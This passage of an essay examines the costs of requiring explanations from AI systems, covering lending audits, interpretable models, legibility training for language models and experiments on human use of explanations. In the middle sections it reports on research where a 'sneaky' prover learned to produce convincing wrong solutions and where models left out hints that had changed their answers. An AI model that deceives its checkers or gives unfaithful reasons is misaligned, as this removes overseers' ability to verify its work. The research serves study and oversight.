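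A regulator could also require lenders to use models simple enough for an examiner to understand completely. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask when this is a mistake. They model a regulator and a lender whose interests may differ from the public's. For example, the lender might understate the risk of default to make more risky loans.

The regulator moves first, deciding which models to allow and what a later audit will examine. The lender then studies its data and builds a model. Once the model is in use, conditions may differ from those in the data. Finally, the regulator audits the model, and the penalty for failing is so severe that no lender would risk it. The regulator doesn't know which lenders have bad motives, and can see only a simplified description of a complex model.

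Simple models give the lender less room to cheat, but also less room to adapt to new information. Blattner and colleagues measure the harm by the square of the distance between the model and the best one. Suppose the best weight to put on an applicant's debts depends on the economy, and a simple rule made in advance typically misses it by 3 points, so the expected harm is 3² = 9. A lender with recent data that was free to set the weight itself could find the right one but shift it by 2 points in its own favour, which does harm of 2² = 4. Letting the lender choose then does less harm than the simple rule, even though the lender cheats. If the lender shifted the weight by 4 points, the harm would be 4² = 16 and the simple rule would be better.

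An audit can reduce the cheating without giving up the flexibility. Blattner and colleagues show that the best audit targets the particular errors from which the lender would profit. General explanation tools can miss these errors because they are designed to preserve as much information as possible about a model's average behaviour. Suppose a lender understates the default risk of one risky group by 20 percentage points, and the group makes up 2 per cent of applicants. The average prediction changes by only 0.4 points, so a summary of the whole model could easily miss the distortion. A single well-chosen question can eliminate the distortion if the lender can gain from only one kind, but some will remain if the lender has more ways to cheat than the audit has questions.

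Checking only the results would be a poor substitute. Defaults can rise because a lender was reckless or because a recession began. If the regulator punished every lender with high defaults, honest lenders might protect themselves by refusing all risky applicants.

This is a good argument against requiring simple models everywhere, but it depends on the regulator knowing in advance how lenders are likely to cheat. It also rests on the assumption that simple models predict less well, while Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations do not reduce accuracy. The 2021 draft describes a test on credit card data but does not report the findings.

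The audits also don't show an applicant why the lender refused her. Their results are not public, so a lender could pass every audit and still be running an oracle from her point of view. Blattner and colleagues' result is about how to stop lenders from misbehaving, and it is compatible with a separate duty to give applicants reasons.

### The price of a one-sentence rule

Walter Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimates how much a firm loses if it must use rules that customers can understand. Zhang means rules that can be stated completely in one sentence, with no hidden weights. An example would be to send a coupon to every Chicago customer who has bought nothing for a month.

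The data come from a shop selling electronics and other durable goods. Before December 2003 the shop ran a trial with 176,961 customers, each with a 50 per cent chance of receiving a 10-dollar coupon. Zhang used 80 per cent of the data to find the most profitable rules and the rest to compare them. Sending everyone a coupon would have earned 2.42 dollars per customer. A neural network that chose the recipients would have earned 3.03 dollars, and the best rule with three clauses 2.80 dollars. Using the simple rule instead of the network would therefore have reduced the shop's profit by 23 cents per customer, or 7.5 per cent. After three clauses, the difference from the neural network was not statistically significant.

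Under the simple rule, the shop would target people who bought a lot at Christmas but spent little in spring, or who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. Its decisions differed from the neural network's for roughly a quarter of customers. Zhang thinks the rule did well because customers responded similarly to the coupon, and expects complex models to have a larger advantage where people differ more or the data are richer.

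Even a small loss can make a firm ignore the law. Zhang imagines a firm with 10 million customers that would lose 2.3 million dollars from one month's promotion by using the simple rule. If it faces a fine of 20 million dollars with a 10 per cent chance of enforcement, its expected penalty is only 2 million. An enforcement rate above 11.5 per cent would make the expected penalty larger than the loss from a single promotion. But a firm that ran a promotion every month would lose 27.6 million dollars a year, so even a certain fine of 20 million would not deter it.

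The 23 cents is a loss to the shop, but not necessarily to society. If the simple rule sends a coupon to a loyal customer who would have bought a coffee maker anyway, the shop loses 10 dollars and the customer saves the same amount. Zhang did not measure how much customers gain from such coupons or from understanding the rule. Coupons are also an easy case for doing without explanations, since few people need to know why they didn't get one.

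In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang adds that opaque targeting can be good for consumers if firms compete strongly. Accurate models help firms make attractive offers, and competition forces them to do so. A monopoly could use the same models to charge each customer the most they would pay.

Suppose a borrower costs a lender 600 dollars to serve, including her risk of default, and would pay up to 1,000 dollars for the loan. A monopoly lender that knew this would charge her nearly 1,000 dollars, while two competing lenders that knew it would bid the price down to about 600. If half of all borrowers were like her, the other half cost 1,000 dollars to serve, and the competing lenders couldn't tell them apart, they would have to charge everyone about 800. Accurate predictions therefore lower her price by about 200 dollars and raise each riskier borrower's by the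 same amount. Competition passes the benefits of accuracy on to customers as a group, but some customers still lose, and they may be the ones who most want an explanation.

### When a weak rule reduces effort

Laws can also do harm by changing who does the work. Many AI products involve two companies. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as summarising medical notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

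The regulator announces the minimum, and the companies agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the general model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes, so large contributions are disproportionately expensive. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

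The table applies their simplest case, in which one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, to companies that share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

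With no rule, the developer contributes because the specialist would not make up for a missing contribution. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and still collect half the revenue from a fairly safe product. The specialist does nearly twice as much work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than before. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest would reduce safety by about a quarter.

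The last row shows that strong rules on both companies can help everyone. Each is willing to contribute more if it can be sure the other will too, and the law provides that assurance. This resembles the earlier case of two firms that would both gain from an enforced industry standard.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026. Yildirim (2026) reported it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, which is broader than the result, because the harm comes from weak rules that apply only to the specialist. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that "weak" means a minimum no higher than the companies would have reached anyway, and adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. He compares the problem to making restaurants inspect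 every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

The study is about safety, but requiring explanations could have a similar effect. Suppose a software company sells a credit model to a lender, and a new law requires only the lender to explain refusals. The software company might stop building models that are easy to explain and leave the lender to add explanations afterwards. If the law accepts any plausible explanation, the lender could comply with a cheap post-hoc method, and applicants might get worse reasons than before.

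How likely this is depends on two conditions. First, the software company must already be putting effort into reasons, or it has no effort to withdraw. Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product earns more, but buyers may pay little for reasons about other people. Second, the lender must be able to do the work instead. A specialist can often add safety checks to a general model, but a lender may be unable to find faithful reasons in a model that its supplier made opaque. If the law required faithful reasons, the lender would have to buy a different model, and the software company would have to improve its product or lose the sale. The danger is therefore greatest when a law covers only the lender and includes no check on whether its explanations are true.

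### People who are not customers

In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, the people who receive explanations also choose the product and pay for it. They may accept a worse explanation in return for a lower price, and the model counts both effects. This reasonably describes someone shopping for car insurance, but not the teachers in Washington, D.C., whose employer chose the model that rated them.

It also fits lending badly. The 2022 version uses a refused loan application to show what an explanation is, yet it assumes that every customer gets a product. A refused applicant gets no loan, so consumer surplus doesn't count her, although she has more use for the explanation than anyone who got a loan.

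The result can reverse when the buyer is not the person the decision is about. In the example where less explanation saved the average customer about 15 dollars, suppose the customers are lenders and the explanations are for their applicants. The lenders would get the lower price, but the applicants would lose the reasons. Less explanation would then do more harm than good if the missing reasons were worth over 15 dollars per decision to the applicants, beyond what the lenders had already counted. A policymaker who looked only at the customers' surplus would miss this loss.

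The result also depends on the assumption that customers can see how good an explanation is. The better firm in the model holds back because it knows some customers will notice and switch to its rival. If customers can't tell a faithful explanation from an invented one, they won't switch, and the firm loses this reason to hold back. Firms would still have little reason to offer anything better than an invented explanation, so the case for a rule would be stronger than the model implies.

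The other models are less vulnerable to this objection. Blattner and colleagues let the regulator care about things lenders ignore, such as equality between social groups, but not about the value of a reason to the person who receives it. Laufer and colleagues' main result is about the product's safety, whoever benefits from it.

Taking decision subjects into account doesn't always favour a mandate, however, because a mandate can also harm them. Imagine that lenders refuse 20 of every 100 applicants without giving reasons. A new law requires reasons, and a small lender closes because it can't afford to comply. Lenders now refuse 25 of the 100 and tell them all why, but five of those 25 would have got a loan before the law. Counting only these 25 people, the law does more good than harm if a reason is worth more than a fifth as much as a loan. That might be true where reasons help people correct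 their files and borrow elsewhere, but it is unlikely if lenders mostly say only that a score was too low.

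## Do reasons cost accuracy?

A law that requires reasons does more harm if lenders must use less accurate models to obey it, and economic models of such laws differ on whether lenders must. They differ on the size of L, the revenue a company loses through lower accuracy, in the inequality s > L + k. A large L gives every company a strong motive to sell oracles, but if L is close to zero, the motive must have another source.

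The evidence differs between models that score people from tables of data, such as credit files, and language models, which write their answers in words.

### A three-line rule for predicting arrests

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When each input has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of missed payments, simple methods often predict about as well as neural networks. Rudin had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes decision that needed a completely opaque model.

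The best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- he or she is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- he or she has more than three prior offences.

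The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS did. It is also less prone to data-entry errors than a model that needs a long form. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 27 per cent chance (0.99¹³⁰) of containing no mistakes.

This comparison is mainly evidence about secrecy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a complex model could beat both. Against that possibility, Rudin cites other studies, in which simple and complex machine-learning methods predicted new offences about equally well.

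In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and opaque entries.

Rudin argues that companies sell opaque models for business reasons, even when simple models perform this well. A company can't charge much for a rule that fits on an index card, because any customer could copy it. In the inequality, that lost income is part of k, the cost of producing and disclosing reasons. Even if L were zero, losing one dollar per application to copying would make the oracle more profitable for the company in the earlier example.

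Finding a good simple model also takes work. The algorithm that produced the three-line rule, CORELS, looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the accuracy she would give up to make the list one rule shorter. With λ = 0.01, a three-rule list that gets 6 per cent of cases wrong scores 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. A five-rule list that gets 5 per cent wrong scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so the algorithm keeps the shorter list. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

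### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect is a reason to doubt this. If many models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple, just as a smooth curve often passes close to a wavy one.

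The effect comes partly from noise, meaning differences in outcome that the data cannot predict. Two applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other loses her job and defaults. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains how noise favours simple models. A very flexible model fits the noise in past cases and then does worse on new ones, so its developer has to limit its complexity. Among simpler models, a larger share are about as good as the best, and the developer can pick one that people can follow. This works even if the process that produced the data was complicated.

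By this argument, an accurate simple model is likely but not guaranteed. There must be enough noise, and simple models must be able to come close to the complex ones. The argument also depends on what counts as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind models in which each input raises or lowers the score at a constant rate. Such a model cannot represent the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off, as a straight line would not. An additive model fits a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so it can represent this pattern, and people can still read the curves.

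Some tasks have almost no noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model that learns finer details is not just fitting noise. Rudin accepts that this is why neural networks dominate work on images and language. Even for images, Rudin's group has built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of earlier photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

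Interpretability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from messy records, some of them from the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models and point out problems in the records, and correcting those problems improved the predictions considerably. L is negative in a case like this, because the company gains accuracy by making its model understandable.

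### What newer comparisons found

Rudin made her claim in 2018, and opaque models have improved since. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues tested the claim against some of the newer models in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). They used ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans in a 2022 health survey had ever had a heart attack. The interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model that can also include curves for pairs of inputs.

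Given a random person who has had a heart attack and a random person who has not, the interpretable model gave the first a higher score 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best opaque model did so 84.4 per cent of the time. Even ordinary logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, reached about 84.1 per cent.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of model. Many published models of this kind score about 89 per cent, and so did all ten here when they could also use an existing diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both are often results of a heart problem that doctors have already found, so they are little help in screening people who don't know they are ill. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 5 points, roughly 50 times the gap between the interpretable model and the best other model.

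The survey had a very large number of cases and a noisy outcome, which are good conditions for a simple model. Results from other data are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares interpretable and opaque models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best opaque model by between 1.5 and 19 points. The paper's proposed method, a neural network with a component that breaks its internal activity into simpler features, matched the best opaque model on one dataset and trailed it by at most 6.4 points on the others. However, people may find such a network harder to follow than a short decision tree. The comparison also did not include an explainable boosting machine.

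*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Two tabular foundation models performed best on average. Developers train such a model in advance on a huge variety of tables, many of them artificial. A lender then shows it past loans, and it makes predictions about new ones without further training. The two models' advantage was largest with few past loans or very few defaults.

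That pattern makes sense, because knowledge from other tables is most useful to a lender with little data of its own. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model scored an average of 0.854 over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, an older opaque method. In the health survey, with about 265,000 training cases, the best foundation model was only 0.001 ahead of XGBoost. Comparisons that used XGBoost as the opaque model may therefore understate how much accuracy a small lender would now give up by choosing an interpretable one. But a model can rank first on average with only a small lead, so a lender would need to know the margin over its own scorecard.

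A lender would also have to find the right interpretable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably show which would perform best. Methods that keep the model small took much longer to train. A lender may therefore have to try several methods, which raises k but not L.

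The loss also depends on how simple the model must be. The shop in Zhang's coupon study lost 7.5 per cent of its profit when it limited itself to a rule that fits in one sentence. An explainable boosting machine with 37 inputs is much harder to state, but its curves still show exactly how much each input added to one person's score. An applicant can therefore learn why the lender refused her even though the whole model doesn't fit in a sentence.

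Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Customers and regulators could then see how much accuracy each product would lose by using an interpretable model, instead of arguing about the loss in general.

### Training for the right answer

Language models are a different case because they can write out reasons at length. Developers often improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the answer is 45, a clear four-line solution and a page of gibberish earn the same reward as long as both end in 45. Training therefore does nothing to preserve clarity, and it reinforces any habit that makes correct answers slightly more frequent, even if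 the habit makes the text harder to read.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many mistakes with the highly trained model's solutions as with less optimised ones.

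Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for clarity as well. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. The verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's training computation and stood in for a human reader. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.
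3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, become training material for the next verifier.

The researchers included the sneaky role because a convincing solution may still be wrong. When they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, it ended up giving wrong answers to more than 80 per cent of the problems. A verifier that has seen many deceptive solutions is harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions whose steps hold up when checked.

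Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with 60 per cent of answers correct instead of 80.

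At those rates, the clearer model makes 40 mistakes in 100 problems and the opaque one makes 20. A reader would have to correct more than half of the clearer model's mistakes, without spoiling any correct answers, to end up with fewer mistakes than the opaque model makes. Correcting mistakes is also harder in mathematics than in lending. Reversing a wrong loan refusal gives the right decision, but a reader who finds a mistake in a calculation still has to work out the answer.

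The experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. It may also overstate the loss of accuracy, because the prover's written steps had to both solve the problem and explain the solution to someone else. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve the problem without restrictions and training another to rewrite the solution clearly.

Kim and Lee tested this idea by training a solver only to get correct answers. They then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

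| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both correctness and clarity | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The remaining cost is training and running a second model, which is part of k. But Kim and Lee used a small model from 2023 and did not test whether people could check the translations. They also note that their combined model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have limited its performance.

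Another weakness of the translator is that it had to write up a wrong answer for the 43 per cent of problems that the solver got wrong. Like a separate program that justifies an oracle's decisions, the translator helps only if the reader can recognise a bad justification. The experiment shows that clear text need not reduce accuracy, but it does not yet show that clear text helps readers find errors.

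### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A solution can be easy to check without describing how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction. Their training is meant to help a reader judge whether a solution is correct, however the prover found it, so it improves justifying reasons, not causal explanations. The difference may not matter to someone checking a sum, but an applicant who wants to predict the lender's next decision needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors the model used.

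Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot always be perfectly faithful and complete, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Rudin gives an example of how an unfaithful explanation can mislead. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in American data. A second program built to explain the first could imitate its predictions fairly well by using race, and would then give race as the reason for them even though the first program did not use it.

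Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask the same multiple-choice question with and without the hint, which might be a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is present, the hint probably changed its answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested a different influence on models' answers by arranging example questions so that the correct answer was always A. Models often followed the pattern, but only one of 426 explanations for the resulting answers mentioned it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent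 of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether rewarding correct answers would make the reasoning more faithful. It did at first, presumably because a model working on hard problems has to put more of its actual reasoning into the text. But faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on a harder one. This fits the account of training above, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the true cause of its answer.

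These rates come from tests of early 2025 models with planted hints, so they don't measure how often explanations in general are false or how current models behave. A model may also leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. The experiments do show that a model can give good answers and fluent reasons without the reasons being faithful. But none of them trained one model to be faithful and compared it with an equally capable one trained only to be right, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy, if any, a model would lose by being faithful.

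### Reasons that may be impossible to convey

Some reasons may be impossible to convey, no matter how much accuracy a system gives up. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, searches through possible sequences of moves, and it could easily show a person the sequences it considered. But it judges how promising each position is with a neural network trained on an enormous number of earlier games, and no short list of reasons captures that judgement.

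Someone could still make AlphaGo produce explanations. It could pick a few sequences of moves that happen to agree with the network's evaluation and present them as the reasons for its move. A person might find them convincing but would learn very little about why the program rated that position higher. AlphaGo could instead rely more on the search, which people can follow, and less on the network. This would let it explain more of its moves but make it a weaker player.

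Having to give reasons may make human experts less accurate too. A Go master who made only the moves he could fully justify to a beginner would be a weaker player. An expert pressed for reasons may also invent a weak argument for a sound judgement, then abandon the judgement when someone refutes the argument. He might do better to say that he can't explain the judgement, and to describe the experience behind it and how often similar judgements have been right. Defenders of oracles likewise offer a track record in place of reasons.

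The argument is strongest for games like Go, where the rules leave nothing to chance and a very fine judgement can affect the result. It is weaker for lending, where noise limits how accurate even the best judgement can be, and simple models get close to that limit. The argument also applies more to complete reasons than to partial ones. AlphaGo can't convey everything behind its evaluation, but it can show how it would answer an opponent's obvious reply, which is enough to correct some misunderstandings.

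*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that explanation can fail even between honest people who share some knowledge and want to understand each other. It models a person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new idea, the explainer has to find a concept that both people know and connect the idea to it. The explainer doesn't know which concepts the other person has, so he tries them one at a time.

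Suppose the explainer knows N concepts, including the one he wants to explain, and shares K of them with the listener. If every concept connects to every other, the average number of attempts he needs is:

N / (K + 1)

An explainer who knows 300 concepts, 9 of them shared, needs 30 attempts on average. With 29 shared, he needs 10. If he knew 3,000 concepts but still shared only 9, he would need 300. Truong and colleagues conclude that greater expertise can make explanation harder.

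Each attempt to explain takes time, so it can be rational to give up. Suppose the explainer thinks every amount of overlap between his concepts and the listener's is equally likely. He should then give his first attempt a 1/2 chance of working. Each failure should lower his estimate of the overlap, so the chance falls to 1/3 for the second attempt, 1/4 for the third, and so on. If success is worth 10 dollars and each attempt costs 1.50 dollars, he should stop after five failures, because the sixth attempt has an expected value of only 10/7, or about 1.43 dollars. If they actually share 9 of the other 299 concepts, he will give up before finding a shared one about 86 per cent of the time.

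Someone who is confident of having a lot in common with the listener will keep trying to explain for longer. Truong and colleagues argue that otherwise people have to reject the expert's answer or accept it on trust. They recommend that AI systems build track records of reliability in particular fields.

The model shows how explanation could fail, but not how often it does. Some of its assumptions favour explanation, such as a listener who accepts any chain of links, however long. Others work against it, such as an explainer who tries concepts more or less at random, when a good teacher would start with what the listener is likely to know or ask her. The claim about expertise also assumes that K stays the same as N grows. If a system knows ten times as many concepts and shares about ten times as many with its user, the number of attempts hardly changes. A language model that has learned from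 human writing may share many concepts with the people it talks to.

Giving reasons in this model also takes time rather than reducing accuracy, so it adds to k. Many informative reasons require very little shared knowledge. An applicant who learns that her file shows a missed payment in March can check it without understanding anything else about the lender's model.

### Which tasks have an accuracy cost

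Requiring reasons usually lowers accuracy little, if at all, when a model scores people from large tables with meaningful inputs, as in many credit, health and criminal justice decisions. A company that sells an oracle for such a task may be protecting its income from copying or avoiding the expense of building an interpretable model, but it can't assume that reasons would make its product less accurate. The size of the loss is less certain for lenders with little data, and it can be substantial if the whole model has to be extremely simple.

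Training a single language model to be clear as well as correct makes it less accurate, at least on school mathematics. Splitting the work between two models may avoid this loss, but only a small experiment supports this, and nobody has shown that people can check the results. It is unknown how much accuracy, if any, models would lose by giving faithful reasons. Requiring complete reasons for judgements like AlphaGo's would make the system worse, and the loss is probably largest where fine distinctions matter most and chance matters least.

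## Do people want reasons, and do reasons improve their decisions?

Even where giving reasons sacrifices little accuracy, a company gains from supplying them only if its buyers will pay for them. How much buyers should pay (the s in s > L + k) depends largely on whether people look at reasons and whether they decide better after reading them. Experiments have tested both, mostly on people who use a system to make decisions about someone else.

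### What people say they want and what they choose to see

In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported that the public values interpretable AI, especially when the stakes are high and resources are scarce. But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they tended to put accuracy first, even under those conditions. That choice may rarely arise in credit scoring, where interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. People also give up nothing by answering a survey, so their answers are a weak guide to what they do when a reason is available and inconvenient.

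In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) offered people predictions and explanations separately. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how to allocate a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. According to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when they could.

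Whether they looked depended on how they earned their bonus. Some received a fixed 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, reports that the second group was more likely to ask for the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to decline the explanation. The difference was largest when participants knew that the explanation might involve race and gender, and it almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Participants with money at stake therefore seem to have avoided specifically the facts that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

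The explanations did change decisions. When they revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, the share of participants who moved towards an equal split rose by 7.4 percentage points, from about 18 to about 26 per cent. Participants could also penalise loan officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties came to 13.3 per cent of the officers' earnings, and were about one and a half times as large for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

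An explanation like this can be valuable to borrowers even though the person making the decision would rather not see it. For such a user, s is negative, so they would not read the explanation even if it were free.

Chan's second experiment found a different reason for low demand. Participants considered a loan that the AI had rated high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. They stated the most they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the rating. They bought the explanation only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that maximum, so they had no motive to misstate it. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

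This news should have made the explanation more valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose the gap causes half of such ratings. Someone who doesn't know about the certificate expects a default whatever the cause, so the explanation is worth nothing to her. Someone who does know might put the chance of repayment at 80 per cent if the gap was the cause, because the rating is then probably wrong, and at 30 per cent if it was not. Without the explanation, her best guess is repayment, which is right 55 per cent of the time. With it, she can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and is right 75 per cent of the time.

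Participants' offers nevertheless fell by 25.6 per cent after they heard about the certificate. Offers rose only when the experiment guided participants through the logic, and then by 23.7 per cent. Low offers are therefore poor evidence that explanations are useless. However, the participants were recruited online, and a bank that buys credit models every year may be better at working out what an explanation is worth.

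### Screening entries for an MIT competition

Reading an explanation may not improve a person's decision. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health equity competition. Of these, 72 were staff or reviewers connected with the programme, and the other 156 were mostly students. Evaluators had two and a half minutes per entry to decide whether it should go through to the next round.

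Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. The table shows how often their decisions matched the AI's recommendation. The first column shows how often they matched it without seeing it.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
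|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| – on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| – on grounds of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. Reasons had a clear additional effect, raising agreement by 12 points, only when the AI recommended rejecting an entry on a judgement, such as that it was not good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. They made no significant difference when the grounds were factual, such as the lack of a prototype. A fluent paragraph is more likely to sway an evaluator on a question of quality, because she can't settle it by checking the entry as she can with a missing prototype.

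The extra agreement did not make decisions better. In the first version of the research, evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation picked higher-quality entries, as rated by outside judges, than those who also saw reasons or those who had no AI. A later version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but that reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the 2026 version again finds an improvement only from recommendations without reasons. The versions differ on whether evaluators who saw reasons did better than those without AI, but they did not do better than those who saw only recommendations in any version.

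Reasons also changed the kind of mistake people made. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which describes the 2026 version, researchers compared the decisions with those of four experts. Evaluators who read reasons let through fewer weak entries but rejected substantially more good ones. That might be acceptable in a search for fraud, where a wrongly flagged case gets a second look, but competition judges may never look at a rejected entry again.

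Based on the agreement rates, reasons led to about 50 more rejections for every 1,000 recommendations to reject. These extra rejections reduce total errors only if more than half of the 50 entries deserved rejection. Quality did not improve, so the extra rejections were probably wrong about as often as they were right, or more often.

### Following right and wrong advice

The MIT result fits earlier research. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explaining a prediction by listing the model's rules or most important inputs often does not improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

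Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, examined why written reasons might not help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Three of the four groups also saw its reasons, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

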